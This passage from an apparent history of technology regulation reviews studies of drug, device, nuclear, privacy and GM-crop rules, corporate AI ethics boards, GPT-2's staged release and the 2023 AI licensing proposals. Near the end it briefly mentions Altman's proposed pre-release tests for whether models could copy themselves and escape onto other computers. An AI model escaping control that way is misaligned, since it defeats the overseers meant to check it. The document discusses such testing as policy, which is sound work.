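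Nobody handled end dates well. RAC had no end date and moved on to reviewing gene therapy as gene splicing became routine. In 1996 NIH announced that it wanted to abolish the committee, but after meeting resistance it kept a smaller one, which it renamed and gave a broader task in 2019. The Ethics Advisory Board did expire, with much worse results, because the requirement to get its approval remained. Letting a committee lapse removes a restriction only if that requirement ends on the same day.

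## 1962 to 2023: what studies of regulation and innovation have measured

Both sides can claim gene splicing as a precedent because nobody can rerun the 1970s without the guidelines. Economists have tried to get round this problem by finding rules that covered some products, firms or countries but not others, and comparing how many new drugs, patents or apps appeared in each group. Most of these studies concern rules that companies had to obey, so they are more relevant to licensing agencies than to advisory panels.

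### Drugs before and after 1962

Until 1962 an American company could sell a new drug if it had sent the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety and the agency had not objected within a fixed period. Then doctors in Europe traced thousands of severe birth defects to thalidomide, a sedative. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the US market under the old law, but the scandal helped Congress pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA gained control over trials on people. The amendments also removed the deadline, so companies had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it, however long that took.

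Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted drugs with a chemical formula that nobody had marketed before. Companies introduced 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 drug law, he fitted an equation to the years 1948–62 that predicted new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. It predicted 41 a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

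He then estimated that by 1970 patients were losing $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never reached the market, and paying about $50 million more because old drugs faced less competition. They saved at most $100–150 million by avoiding drugs that didn't work. By his estimate, the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all their drug spending. He also argued that the law had hardly filtered out bad drugs, and that an arbitrary quota would have had much the same effect.

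Both conclusions have problems. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted, so the result depends on whether his equation correctly predicted a recovery. He estimated the equation from 15 annual figures and included no measure of whether the easy discoveries were running out. As for filtering, his own tally of American Medical Association reviews shows that experts rated 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 as doubtful or poor value, against 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The share fell by half, although a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

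The most useful reply came from a comparison with Britain, which began reviewing the safety of new drugs in 1963 but did not require formal proof that they worked until 1971. If research was getting harder everywhere, or thalidomide had made every company cautious, British firms should have suffered too. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) counted the drugs that each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars it had spent on research.

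| Period | New drugs per $1 million of research, US | New drugs per $1 million of research, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By the late 1960s, the return on research had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American return would otherwise have fallen only as much as the British one, the law roughly halved it. A fuller statistical analysis similarly estimated that the law multiplied the cost of a new drug by 2.3, or by 1.86 when Grabowski and colleagues measured the law's strictness by approval times. These figures may be too low, because British firms also designed drugs for American customers and American rules may have reduced their productivity too. However, the baseline covers only two years. The comparison supports Peltzman on the direction of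 the effect, but not his claim that the law explains all of the decline.

His 1973 article left safety out and conceded that its method did not suit unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, though he reported that the law looked worse in a companion study of those drugs. Later researchers have counted lives both saved and lost. From 1992 drug companies paid the FDA fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew had taken at most 56,000. In the same year Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, so hurrying the reviewers did some harm, even if the benefits outweighed it.

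*Peltzman Revisited* finds very large net benefits from the fast approval of vaccines in 2020. It also finds that easier entry for generic drugs discourages innovation but leaves consumers better off overall, because competition lowers prices. Counting only new inventions would make that reform look like a failure.

### Medical devices and the cost of going first

Earlier research found that the first drug to treat a disease got through FDA review slightly faster than later ones. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, found the opposite for high-risk medical devices such as pacemakers. In approvals from 1977 to 2007, the first device of a new type spent 34% longer under review than the second, a difference of 7.2 months. She estimated that this delay accounted for at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a device to market.

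Stern found that the first heart device in a new FDA category took five to seven months longer to pass review, even when the FDA already knew the technology. The FDA sometimes puts a familiar kind of device into a new category after a design change, as it did with implanted defibrillators that had two electrodes in the heart instead of one. Such devices should have passed quickly if the delay came from reviewers needing time to understand a new technology. Being the first device with a given function made no further difference that she could detect.

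The trouble seems to have been that neither side knew what an application should contain. The FDA published its criteria for drug-coated stents (tubes that hold arteries open) in 2008, after companies had submitted five such stents and it had approved four. Stern compared approval times for heart devices before and after the agency published such guidance, and matched the devices with similar ones that never received any. In her most cautious estimate, guidance cut approval times by 6.1 months, or 41%.

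The sample is small, with 64 applications, only 15 of which came after guidance. The FDA also chose which devices to write guidance for, and it may have picked those it was already learning to review faster. Matching can correct only for differences that researchers can observe, which don't include what reviewers understood. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), also reports that small firms are less likely to go first. If the finding about guidance is right, an AI licensing agency could remove much of the delay it causes by publishing its tests before companies apply, provided it knows early enough what to test for.

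Strict testing also produces information. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared Europe with the United States, which required more testing before sale, and found patterns consistent with the extra testing producing valuable information. An earlier version of the paper estimated that US requirements were close to the best level and that more testing before sale could raise the benefits to Europe by 20%. Without any information from testing, the risk would shut down the market. These estimates depend on the paper's model of how buyers learn, but they show how a rule that delays each product can still enlarge a market.

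Europe has since tightened its rules. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports that medical devices take a median of 19 to 22 months to get from application to certificate, and attributes a substantial part of the wait to steps before and after the technical assessment. The figures come from an industry survey whose respondents chose to take part, so they may overstate the delays.

Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened after the FDA loosened its rules for certain established types of medical device. Companies, especially smaller and less experienced ones, produced more and better new technology. Prices fell for the procedures that used the devices, and serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly. Rogers suggests that companies took more care because looser regulation exposed them to more lawsuits.

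Testing can still be very valuable despite that result, because the FDA loosened its rules for devices that doctors had used for years, when another trial would have taught them little. Together, the device studies support the Asilomar approach of starting with strict rules and relaxing them later.

### Nuclear power's rising costs

Opponents of licensing often point to American nuclear power, where construction almost stopped under a powerful regulator. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, examined 107 US plants and found that construction costs more than doubled with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity. For three of the four standard designs they examined, the first plant cost less than any later plant that repeated the design.

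They then divided the cost of one common design into 61 parts. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. A government cost database from 1988 listed reasons for the increase but did not measure how much each one contributed. Many involved regulation, such as continual new safety rules, designers' reactions to them, and work that builders had to redo when requirements changed.

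To get closer to a measurement, the researchers studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attributed about 30% of the rise in its cost from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on the site. The building's direct costs were only 3–4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, so this figure does not mean that safety rules caused 30% of the rise in the cost of nuclear power. The researchers also assigned causes partly by engineering judgement.

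Regulation's true share could be higher. A later redesign made the steel shell five times as thick, partly to let the reactor cool without an operator's help in an emergency, and Eash-Gates and colleagues counted this change as research and development. They also acknowledged that safety rules may have contributed indirectly to falling productivity. Yet much of the wasted labour had little to do with regulators. Skilled workers in one set of interviews were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and crews that got in each other's way. MIT News fairly described changes in safety rules as one of numerous factors.

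Every group of American reactors was regulated, so the study has no unregulated group to compare its plants with. It also leaves out any accidents that the rules prevented and any deaths from the coal that power companies burned instead of building reactors. Counting the prevented accidents would make the rules look better, while counting the coal deaths would make them look worse. The evidence is clearest for requirements that changed during construction, because a builder who has already poured the concrete has to pay for the work twice.

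### When rules favour large companies

Evidence from other industries gives some support to the Dossier's complaint that small AI companies could not afford to comply. French firms take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, including a works council and profit-sharing. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied patenting around this threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023). The share of firms that patent generally rises with size, but it drops just below 50 employees. When demand grew in their export markets, most firms patented more, but those just under the threshold responded much less, presumably because growth would push them over it.

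The three economists fitted a model to this behaviour and estimated that the duties reduce innovation in France by a little over 5%. The reduction was confined to minor improvements. Only a breakthrough justified growing past the threshold, so firms near it aimed for bigger inventions. The national figure depends on the model, and the duties come from employment rules that have nothing to do with dangerous products. Still, any AI law that starts at a fixed number of employees or dollars gives companies the same reason to stay just below it.

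The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a closer parallel to AI. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). About a third of the available apps disappeared, which need not matter much because many apps have hardly any users. Launches of new apps also fell by half. Janssen and colleagues argue that this removes future hits, because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. In their model, users lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps in the long run.

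These numbers are less reliable than the French ones. Developers sell apps worldwide, so there was no clearly unaffected group of apps for comparison, and Google was also tightening its own store rules in 2018. The estimated loss to users leaves out the value of privacy, which the law was meant to protect, so an app that vanished because it had been selling its users' locations counts as a loss.

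Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied who gained from the GDPR by tracking the outside services, such as advertising and analytics, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these services for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration in that market rose by 17%, mostly to the advantage of Google and Facebook. The change had faded by the end of 2018. Google had not designed the law to hurt its rivals, so a rule can favour large firms without the lobbying that capture theory describes.

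### Rules that encourage invention

The business scholar Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules could make companies more competitive, a claim economists call the Porter hypothesis. In a 1995 article, he and Claas van der Linde gave the example of Dutch flower growers, who faced pressure to stop polluting the soil and water with pesticides. The growers moved to closed greenhouses that recirculated the water, which cut their costs and improved the flowers. Porter thought rules worked best when they set a goal and left companies to find the method.

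Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney objected in the same journal that companies look for profitable savings without being told to. For regulation to reveal such savings regularly, managers would have to be overlooking them on a large scale. Porter replied that managers have limited time and information, and that a new rule can direct their attention to waste. That surely happens sometimes, but a few success stories cannot establish how often.

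Later evidence supports the modest claim that rules can stimulate the kind of invention they reward. David Popp studied devices that remove sulphur dioxide from power station smoke. Before 1990, new American coal plants had to install them, and inventors made them cheaper to run but no better at removing pollution. Then Congress capped total emissions and let companies trade permits. Each extra tonne removed was now worth money, and inventors started making the devices more effective. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre compared firms in the EU's carbon market with similar firms outside it, and found that the market had increased low-carbon patenting among the regulated firms by up to 10% without reducing their other patents.

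The bolder claim, that such rules usually pay for themselves, has less support. Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson found that stricter air quality rules reduced the productivity of polluting American factories by about 4.8%, compared with factories in counties with looser rules. Their measure leaves out the effects of cleaner air on people's health. For AI, Popp's result suggests looking closely at what a rule rewards. If a law requires safety documents, companies will write better documents, but they will invent better safety methods only if somebody can measure the result.

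### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In 1990 the European Community required companies to get approval before releasing genetically modified (GM) organisms. Regulators approved several crops, but they approved no new GM products between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 five governments said they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay.

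GM research shrank during those years. A survey that the European Commission's research centre published in 2003 found that applications for field trials had fallen by 76% since 1998. Of the companies and institutes that replied, 39% had cancelled GM research. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, has become established on European farms, mainly in Spain.

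Critics of precaution treat this as proof that rules can stop a technology, while defenders say that regulators were following the public. British consumers had just lived through "mad cow" disease, which the government had assured them was no danger to people. By 1999, supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own products, so a farmer with permission to plant GM maize might still have found no buyer. Because the halt and the boycott happened at the same time, the fall in research cannot show how much each contributed.

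How much European farms lost is also uncertain. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops had, on average, raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%, with larger gains in developing countries. In 2016 the US National Academies found no good evidence that GM food was more dangerous to eat than conventional food, and no sign that GM crops had made national yields in the United States grow faster. Europe therefore seems to have avoided little harm to health, while its farmers' losses may have been modest. The losses may have been greater abroad. Zambia refused GM food aid during a famine in 2002, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe.

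The halt was also much harder to undo than the one on gene splicing. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made by newer gene-editing methods fell under the same GM law, even when the change could have occurred naturally. The Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on a version in December 2025, more than 27 years after the halt began. That version would exempt many plants that conventional breeding could also have produced, but keep stricter rules for those that tolerate herbicides. Anyone who proposes a temporary stop for AI needs to explain who could end it and how.

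### Who built the internet

Opponents of AI regulation also have a favourite success story, the commercial internet. In July 1997 the Clinton administration's *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* said that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online business. Where government had to act, it should keep the law predictable, minimal and simple. In 1996 Congress had already protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. American companies went on to dominate the commercial internet, and Thierer treats the framework as a model for other new technologies.

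Supporters of public steering begin the history earlier. The US Defense Department paid for the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, and ordered its users to switch on 1 January 1983 to the basic protocols the internet still uses. The National Science Foundation then funded the main American network for universities and restricted commercial traffic on it until the early 1990s. Telephone regulation also helped, because in 1980 the Federal Communications Commission left data services largely unregulated but required the dominant telephone company to provide its lines to competitors in that business.

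The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a committee that first met in 1986, also wrote many of the internet's technical rules. Anyone can submit a draft standard and join the discussion. A working group debates the draft, mostly by email, and the chair decides whether there is "rough consensus" instead of holding a formal vote. A steering group reviews the result before publication. Participants value working software highly, because flaws that a committee has missed show up when two programs cannot exchange data.

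The IETF can't make anyone use its standards. In 1995 it published the first version of IPv6, which provides far more internet addresses, but thirty years later only about half of Google's users were connecting through it. The delay did not put anyone in danger. Companies adopt a shared protocol because it lets them reach each other's customers, whereas a company that skips a costly AI safety test may gain an advantage over those that run it. The IETF is therefore a good precedent for common test methods but a poor one for restraining a race among AI companies.

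The two versions of the story mostly describe different periods, and both can be true. Public money and committees built the network, then the government largely left alone the businesses built on it. But neither side can show how much the factor it favours contributed. Europe used the same protocols and produced fewer internet giants, but this is weak evidence for the American framework because American firms also had far more venture capital and a huge market with one main language. Committees with government backing could also fail. International standards bodies spent years on a rival set of protocols called OSI, and from 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy equipment that supported them, but OSI lost to the simpler protocols that people were already using.

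### What these studies cannot show about AI

People usually choose historical cases because they already know the outcome. Opponents of regulation cite nuclear power and GM crops, while supporters cite commercial aviation, which grew enormously under federal licensing. A list of famous failures can't show how often regulation fails, because it leaves out regulated industries that get little attention, such as lifts and domestic wiring.

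Studies that count products avoid some of this selection but have trouble measuring the benefit of preventing rare disasters. Suppose a rule reduces innovation by 5% a year and prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise occur once a century on average. In about 82% of twenty-year periods, no catastrophe would have occurred even without the rule, so a careful study would usually find less innovation and no benefit. It would find the same if the rule prevented nothing. There can be no sample of past human extinctions, so estimates of the benefit of preventing one have to come from evidence about AI systems themselves.

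There is also little evidence on whether early regulation helps, which is central to the case for AI committees. Drug companies were already large when Congress acted in 1962, and the GDPR arrived more than twenty years after the commercial web. To test the Collingridge dilemma properly, researchers would need many similar technologies that governments began to regulate at different stages of development. The British and American experience with embryo research comes closer to such a test, but two countries with very different politics are not enough to show whether acting early helps.

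Researchers have only begun to measure the effects of AI rules directly. In April 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's privacy regulator. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found that Italian output fell by about half over the first two working days, then recovered. More Italians also turned to tools that disguise a user's location. These findings concern the loss of access to a finished product, and may have little bearing on how a licensing rule would affect the people building one.

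Release dates are another possible measure. In the summer of 2024 Apple held back its new AI features from iPhones in the EU and blamed a competition law, the Digital Markets Act, then released them there the following spring. Meta withheld a model from Europe the same summer and complained of unpredictable regulation. But a company lobbying against a law has a reason to blame it for delays. The EU's AI Act has applied to the makers of general-purpose models only since August 2025, so there has been little time to separate its effects from those of older laws, energy prices and the supply of investment.

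## 2015 to 2022: the first AI ethics boards and the first charges of hype

Companies set up AI ethics boards years before any government passed a broad law on AI. Most could only advise, and several faded away or collapsed without changing any decision that the public knows of. A board at a company that sells equipment to the police did better. In the same years, critics began to argue that warnings about AI worked as advertising for it.

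### DeepMind and the Partnership on AI

When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to create an ethics and safety board. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, understood that Google's offer was not the highest and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of this promise, according to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* In January 2016, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said only that the board had convened and its members were still learning about the issues. Three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the board or what it discussed.

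The board may have had great power on paper. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that gave the board control of DeepMind's core artificial general intelligence (AGI) technology whenever the company created it. AGI means software that could match people at intellectual tasks. Hodson's sources were anonymous, and one said that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. Even if the contract was as strong as the sources claimed, the board could not use this power until somebody declared that AGI existed. Later press accounts describe a single meeting with outsiders, held in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, helped found the rival laboratory OpenAI that December.

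DeepMind was much more open about a second panel, which reviewed its work with British hospitals. Its members included the editor of the Lancet. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who set up the panel, said the members would be unpaid and could speak publicly. The panel published annual reports, which made it more useful to outsiders but couldn't protect it from a reorganisation by the parent company. In November 2018 Google announced that its new health division would take over the hospital work, and it wound up the panel.

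DeepMind, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice for the industry, and charities and universities soon joined. The Partnership could publish advice but could not require members to follow it. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020, saying it had seen no sign that the Partnership had changed how its corporate members behaved.

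### Europe's experts and "ethics washing"

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group to write ethics guidelines for AI and then recommend policy. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company employees among its 52 members, or 26 people from industry counting lobbyists. Only four members were experts in ethics. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, the Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data.

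The group asked Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", or things that should never be done with AI. After several workshops, they proposed limits on autonomous weapons research, citizen scoring, automated facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry members pressed the group to drop the term, and the final guidelines of April 2019 contained neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Companies could ignore the guidelines without legal penalty.

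Metzinger called the result "ethics washing". He meant that companies encourage a long debate about ethics to delay or prevent laws that would disrupt their business. Others had already used the term, including Wagner the year before in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. In extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre under the title *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger described the guidelines as a compromise he wasn't proud of, but also as the best text in the world on the subject.

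Metzinger accused companies of making AI sound too safe, and Ursula Pachl, who represented consumers in the group, also said that industry members played down the risks. Metzinger had wanted a section on unlikely long-term dangers such as superintelligent systems, but the group reduced it to a footnote after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed. Within a few years of these 2019 complaints, other critics suspected companies of advertising the danger as marketing. Evidence for one charge is not evidence for the other, although a company could do both at different times.

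The claim about delay has some support. In November 2018 the group interrupted its discussion of new laws because it feared that the guidelines would be late. But the debate did not prevent regulation. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans social scoring, restricts live face recognition by police in public places and requires that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot. It therefore includes three of the four red lines in some form and enforces them with fines, but it exempts military AI. The Act also cites the group's guidelines, so they probably influenced the law more than Metzinger expected when he lost the argument.

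### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council with eight members, including a behavioural economist, a former diplomat and Floridi. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would meet four times that year and that Google planned to publish a report on the discussions. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019) that the council could not veto projects.

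Critics objected to the people Google had picked for the council. Kay Coles James led the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and an employee petition called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", as Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019) reported. About 2,300 employees signed it, according to AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week*. Another member, Dyan Gibbens, ran a drone company, and her appointment revived an earlier quarrel over Google's work on military drone footage. The economist, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

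Bryson (2019), in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, wrote that the council's members had expected to spend their entire first day looking for weaknesses in Google's face recognition policy. She had found the Google staff she spoke to "profoundly disturbed" by what the technology could do. Her account suggests that at least some people at Google wanted real criticism, though nobody can say whether the company would have acted on it.

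Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quoted a Vox article that proposed a better design for the board. The board would publish specific recommendations, and Google would say whether it had followed them and why. Google could still reject a recommendation, but it would have to do so publicly.

### The board that changed a product

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, created an AI ethics board in 2018 with experts on policing, civil liberties and computer science. The board was advisory but published reports. The first, in June 2019, recommended keeping face recognition out of body cameras because the technology was unreliable and less accurate for some ethnic groups. Axon agreed. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members also credited the board with persuading Axon to withdraw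 a tool that collected data from social media.

In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. The trial would have limited the drones to situations where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. Members took seriously the possibility that the drones could save lives, and they had worked out safeguards, including a ban on autonomous weapons and a requirement that local legislators approve any use. But the majority doubted that police departments would reliably enforce such rules, according to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*.

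Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far bigger plan to place armed drones in schools and public buildings in advance and link them to surveillance cameras. The board had never reviewed this use. In *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), its former chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had begged Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult the board first, as its operating principles required. Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June, and Axon said it was halting the project.

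The victory was partial. By the time the former members published their reasons, Axon was again promoting armed drones at a company conference, and in 2023 it bought a maker of military drones. The decision on face recognition lasted longer, but in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list.

| Body | Who chose the members | Power to block | Published its views | Known effect |
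|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind ethics board | Unknown | Over future AGI only, according to Hodson's sources | No | None |
| Partnership on AI | Founding companies, then the Partnership | None | Yes | None on its corporate members, according to Access Now |
| EU expert group | European Commission | None | Yes | Guidelines that the AI Act later cited |
| Google advisory council | Google | None | Closed before it could | None |
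| Axon ethics board | Axon | None | Yes | Face recognition kept out of body cameras for about six years |

None of these bodies could stop an existing product. Google and Axon also chose their own critics. Google's choices led to an argument, and Axon could carry on without the people who resigned. Publishing advice seems to have helped Axon's board, because customers and reporters could see when the company didn't follow it. But publishing advice was not enough for the Partnership on AI, and Axon had other reasons to listen. Its customers are police departments that answer to elected officials. In 2019 its chief executive also thought face recognition was too inaccurate for police work, so the board may have won most easily where Axon already had doubts.

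A formal power to block would not have solved everything either. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but reinstated him within days.

### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

OpenAI faced an early version of the marketing charge in February 2019, a month before Google announced its council. It had built GPT-2, a model trained on about 8 million web pages to predict the next word, which could continue a passage for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version, the training data and the training code. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, was one of the paper's six authors.

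Its stated reason was that people might use the program to write fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online. Nobody at OpenAI claimed that GPT-2 could cause a catastrophe. The company called its decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and expected other researchers to be able to reproduce the model. It then released the program in stages:

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available | Share of the full model's size |
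|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Much of the press coverage was less restrained. The British newspaper Metro reported that OpenAI had built an AI so powerful it had to stay locked up "for the good of humanity". OpenAI had let some journalists try the full model before the announcement, but most researchers could not test it. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while preventing other scientists from checking its work.

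By August two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released their own copy of the full-sized model and estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in computing. When OpenAI published the original in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of the program's writing, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-sized version, so withholding the full version had offered little protection.

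In 2022 OpenAI staff described what they had learned from GPT-2 and its more capable successor, GPT-3. They had caught hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, but for a much wider range of purposes than the political disinformation they had worried about. They had not expected spam for dubious medical products, for example, to be so common. Their account suggests that OpenAI was right to expect abuse of language models but wrong about its main form, and probably too early in expecting it from GPT-2. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the account, resigned from Axon's board three months later.

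OpenAI had no commercial language product to sell when it gave its warning in February 2019, and its first came 16 months later. But it did need money. It created a profit-making arm in March and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. The publicity may have helped attract the investment, but so might the model, which impressed people who thought the warning was silly. OpenAI's reputation among researchers also suffered, and many of them now mocked its name. The modest warning produced extravagant headlines, but that doesn't establish that OpenAI wanted them. Critics recalled the episode when Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in 2026.

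### Vinsel's "criti-hype"

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) for criticism that depends on a technology's sales claims and spreads them further. When a company claims that its invention will transform society, the critic accepts the prediction but says the transformation will be a disaster. Readers may come away disliking the company but believing more firmly that its product works.

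One of Vinsel's examples was *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 film in which former technology workers describe how social media manipulate their users. Another was Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), which argues that companies use personal data to predict and shape behaviour. Vinsel thought both overstated these companies' control over people's minds. Advertisers pay for that control, so a critic who exaggerates it supports the companies' sales pitch. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects this to the writer Cory Doctorow's joke that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray".

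Vinsel also criticised universities. The Human Genome Project had set aside a share of its budget for research on ethical and social questions, and nanotechnology programmes later did something similar. Scholars could therefore win grants by worrying about changes that promoters had promised but that might never happen. Vinsel borrowed the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with the ones people actually suffer from. He objected partly to the wasted effort, because a researcher who studies the ethics of imaginary machines has less time to study the harm that ordinary ones do. He returned to this point in a 2024 essay, which the National Education Policy Center summarised in *Start Where the Pain Is*.

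Critics who follow that advice run into the Collingridge dilemma. Vinsel's argument also depends on the sales claims being inflated. If a company says its product can do something dangerous, and it can, repeating the claim is accurate reporting. Calling the criticism "criti-hype" doesn't establish whether the company's claim is true, so somebody still has to test the product.

Vinsel claimed less about motive than many people who use his word. He said that grants and attention reward alarming criticism, but he did not say that the critics were insincere or worked for the companies they attacked. His main targets were outsiders such as film-makers and academics, so he wrote little about why a company would warn people about its own product. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode about his idea, went further. Its introduction described the fear that new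 technologies will ruin us as what "people tell you when they're selling something". Vinsel used examples to support his claim about the effect of such warnings, but he did not measure whether alarming criticism makes anyone buy a product or invest in the company that makes it.

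## 2023 and 2024: licensing proposals, the extinction statement and California's SB 1047

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following May the US Senate was discussing whether AI companies should need a licence. In ten weeks of spring 2023, researchers and executives made four public appeals about the dangers of AI. One asked for a temporary stop, two asked for an agency with power over new models, and the last asked for no particular policy, though people often remember all four as one campaign.

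### Four appeals in ten weeks

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. By early May more than 27,000 people had signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that the pause would not affect most AI research or any product already on sale.

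Nobody had settled who would decide whether a planned model was "more powerful than GPT-4", a problem that Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, raised in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. A developer doesn't know exactly what a model can do until it has been trained. Computing power could have served as a substitute measure, but OpenAI had not published how much it used for GPT-4. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, two weeks before the date on the letter. That makes his motives easy to doubt, but it isn't evidence about the motives of the thousands of academics who also signed.

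On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee. When a senator asked the witnesses for specific reforms, Altman proposed a new federal agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Models would have to pass tests before release, including tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers. Independent auditors would check the results.

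He said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power used in training, but he preferred one based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Smaller companies, academic researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use, would face lighter rules. He told senators that he wanted licensing for much more powerful future systems and that the models of 2023 did not need it.

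The other two witnesses made different proposals. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release, and an agency that could recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for risky uses of AI, such as its use in elections, and thought existing regulators could enforce them. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether there should be a new agency, she said she didn't think so.

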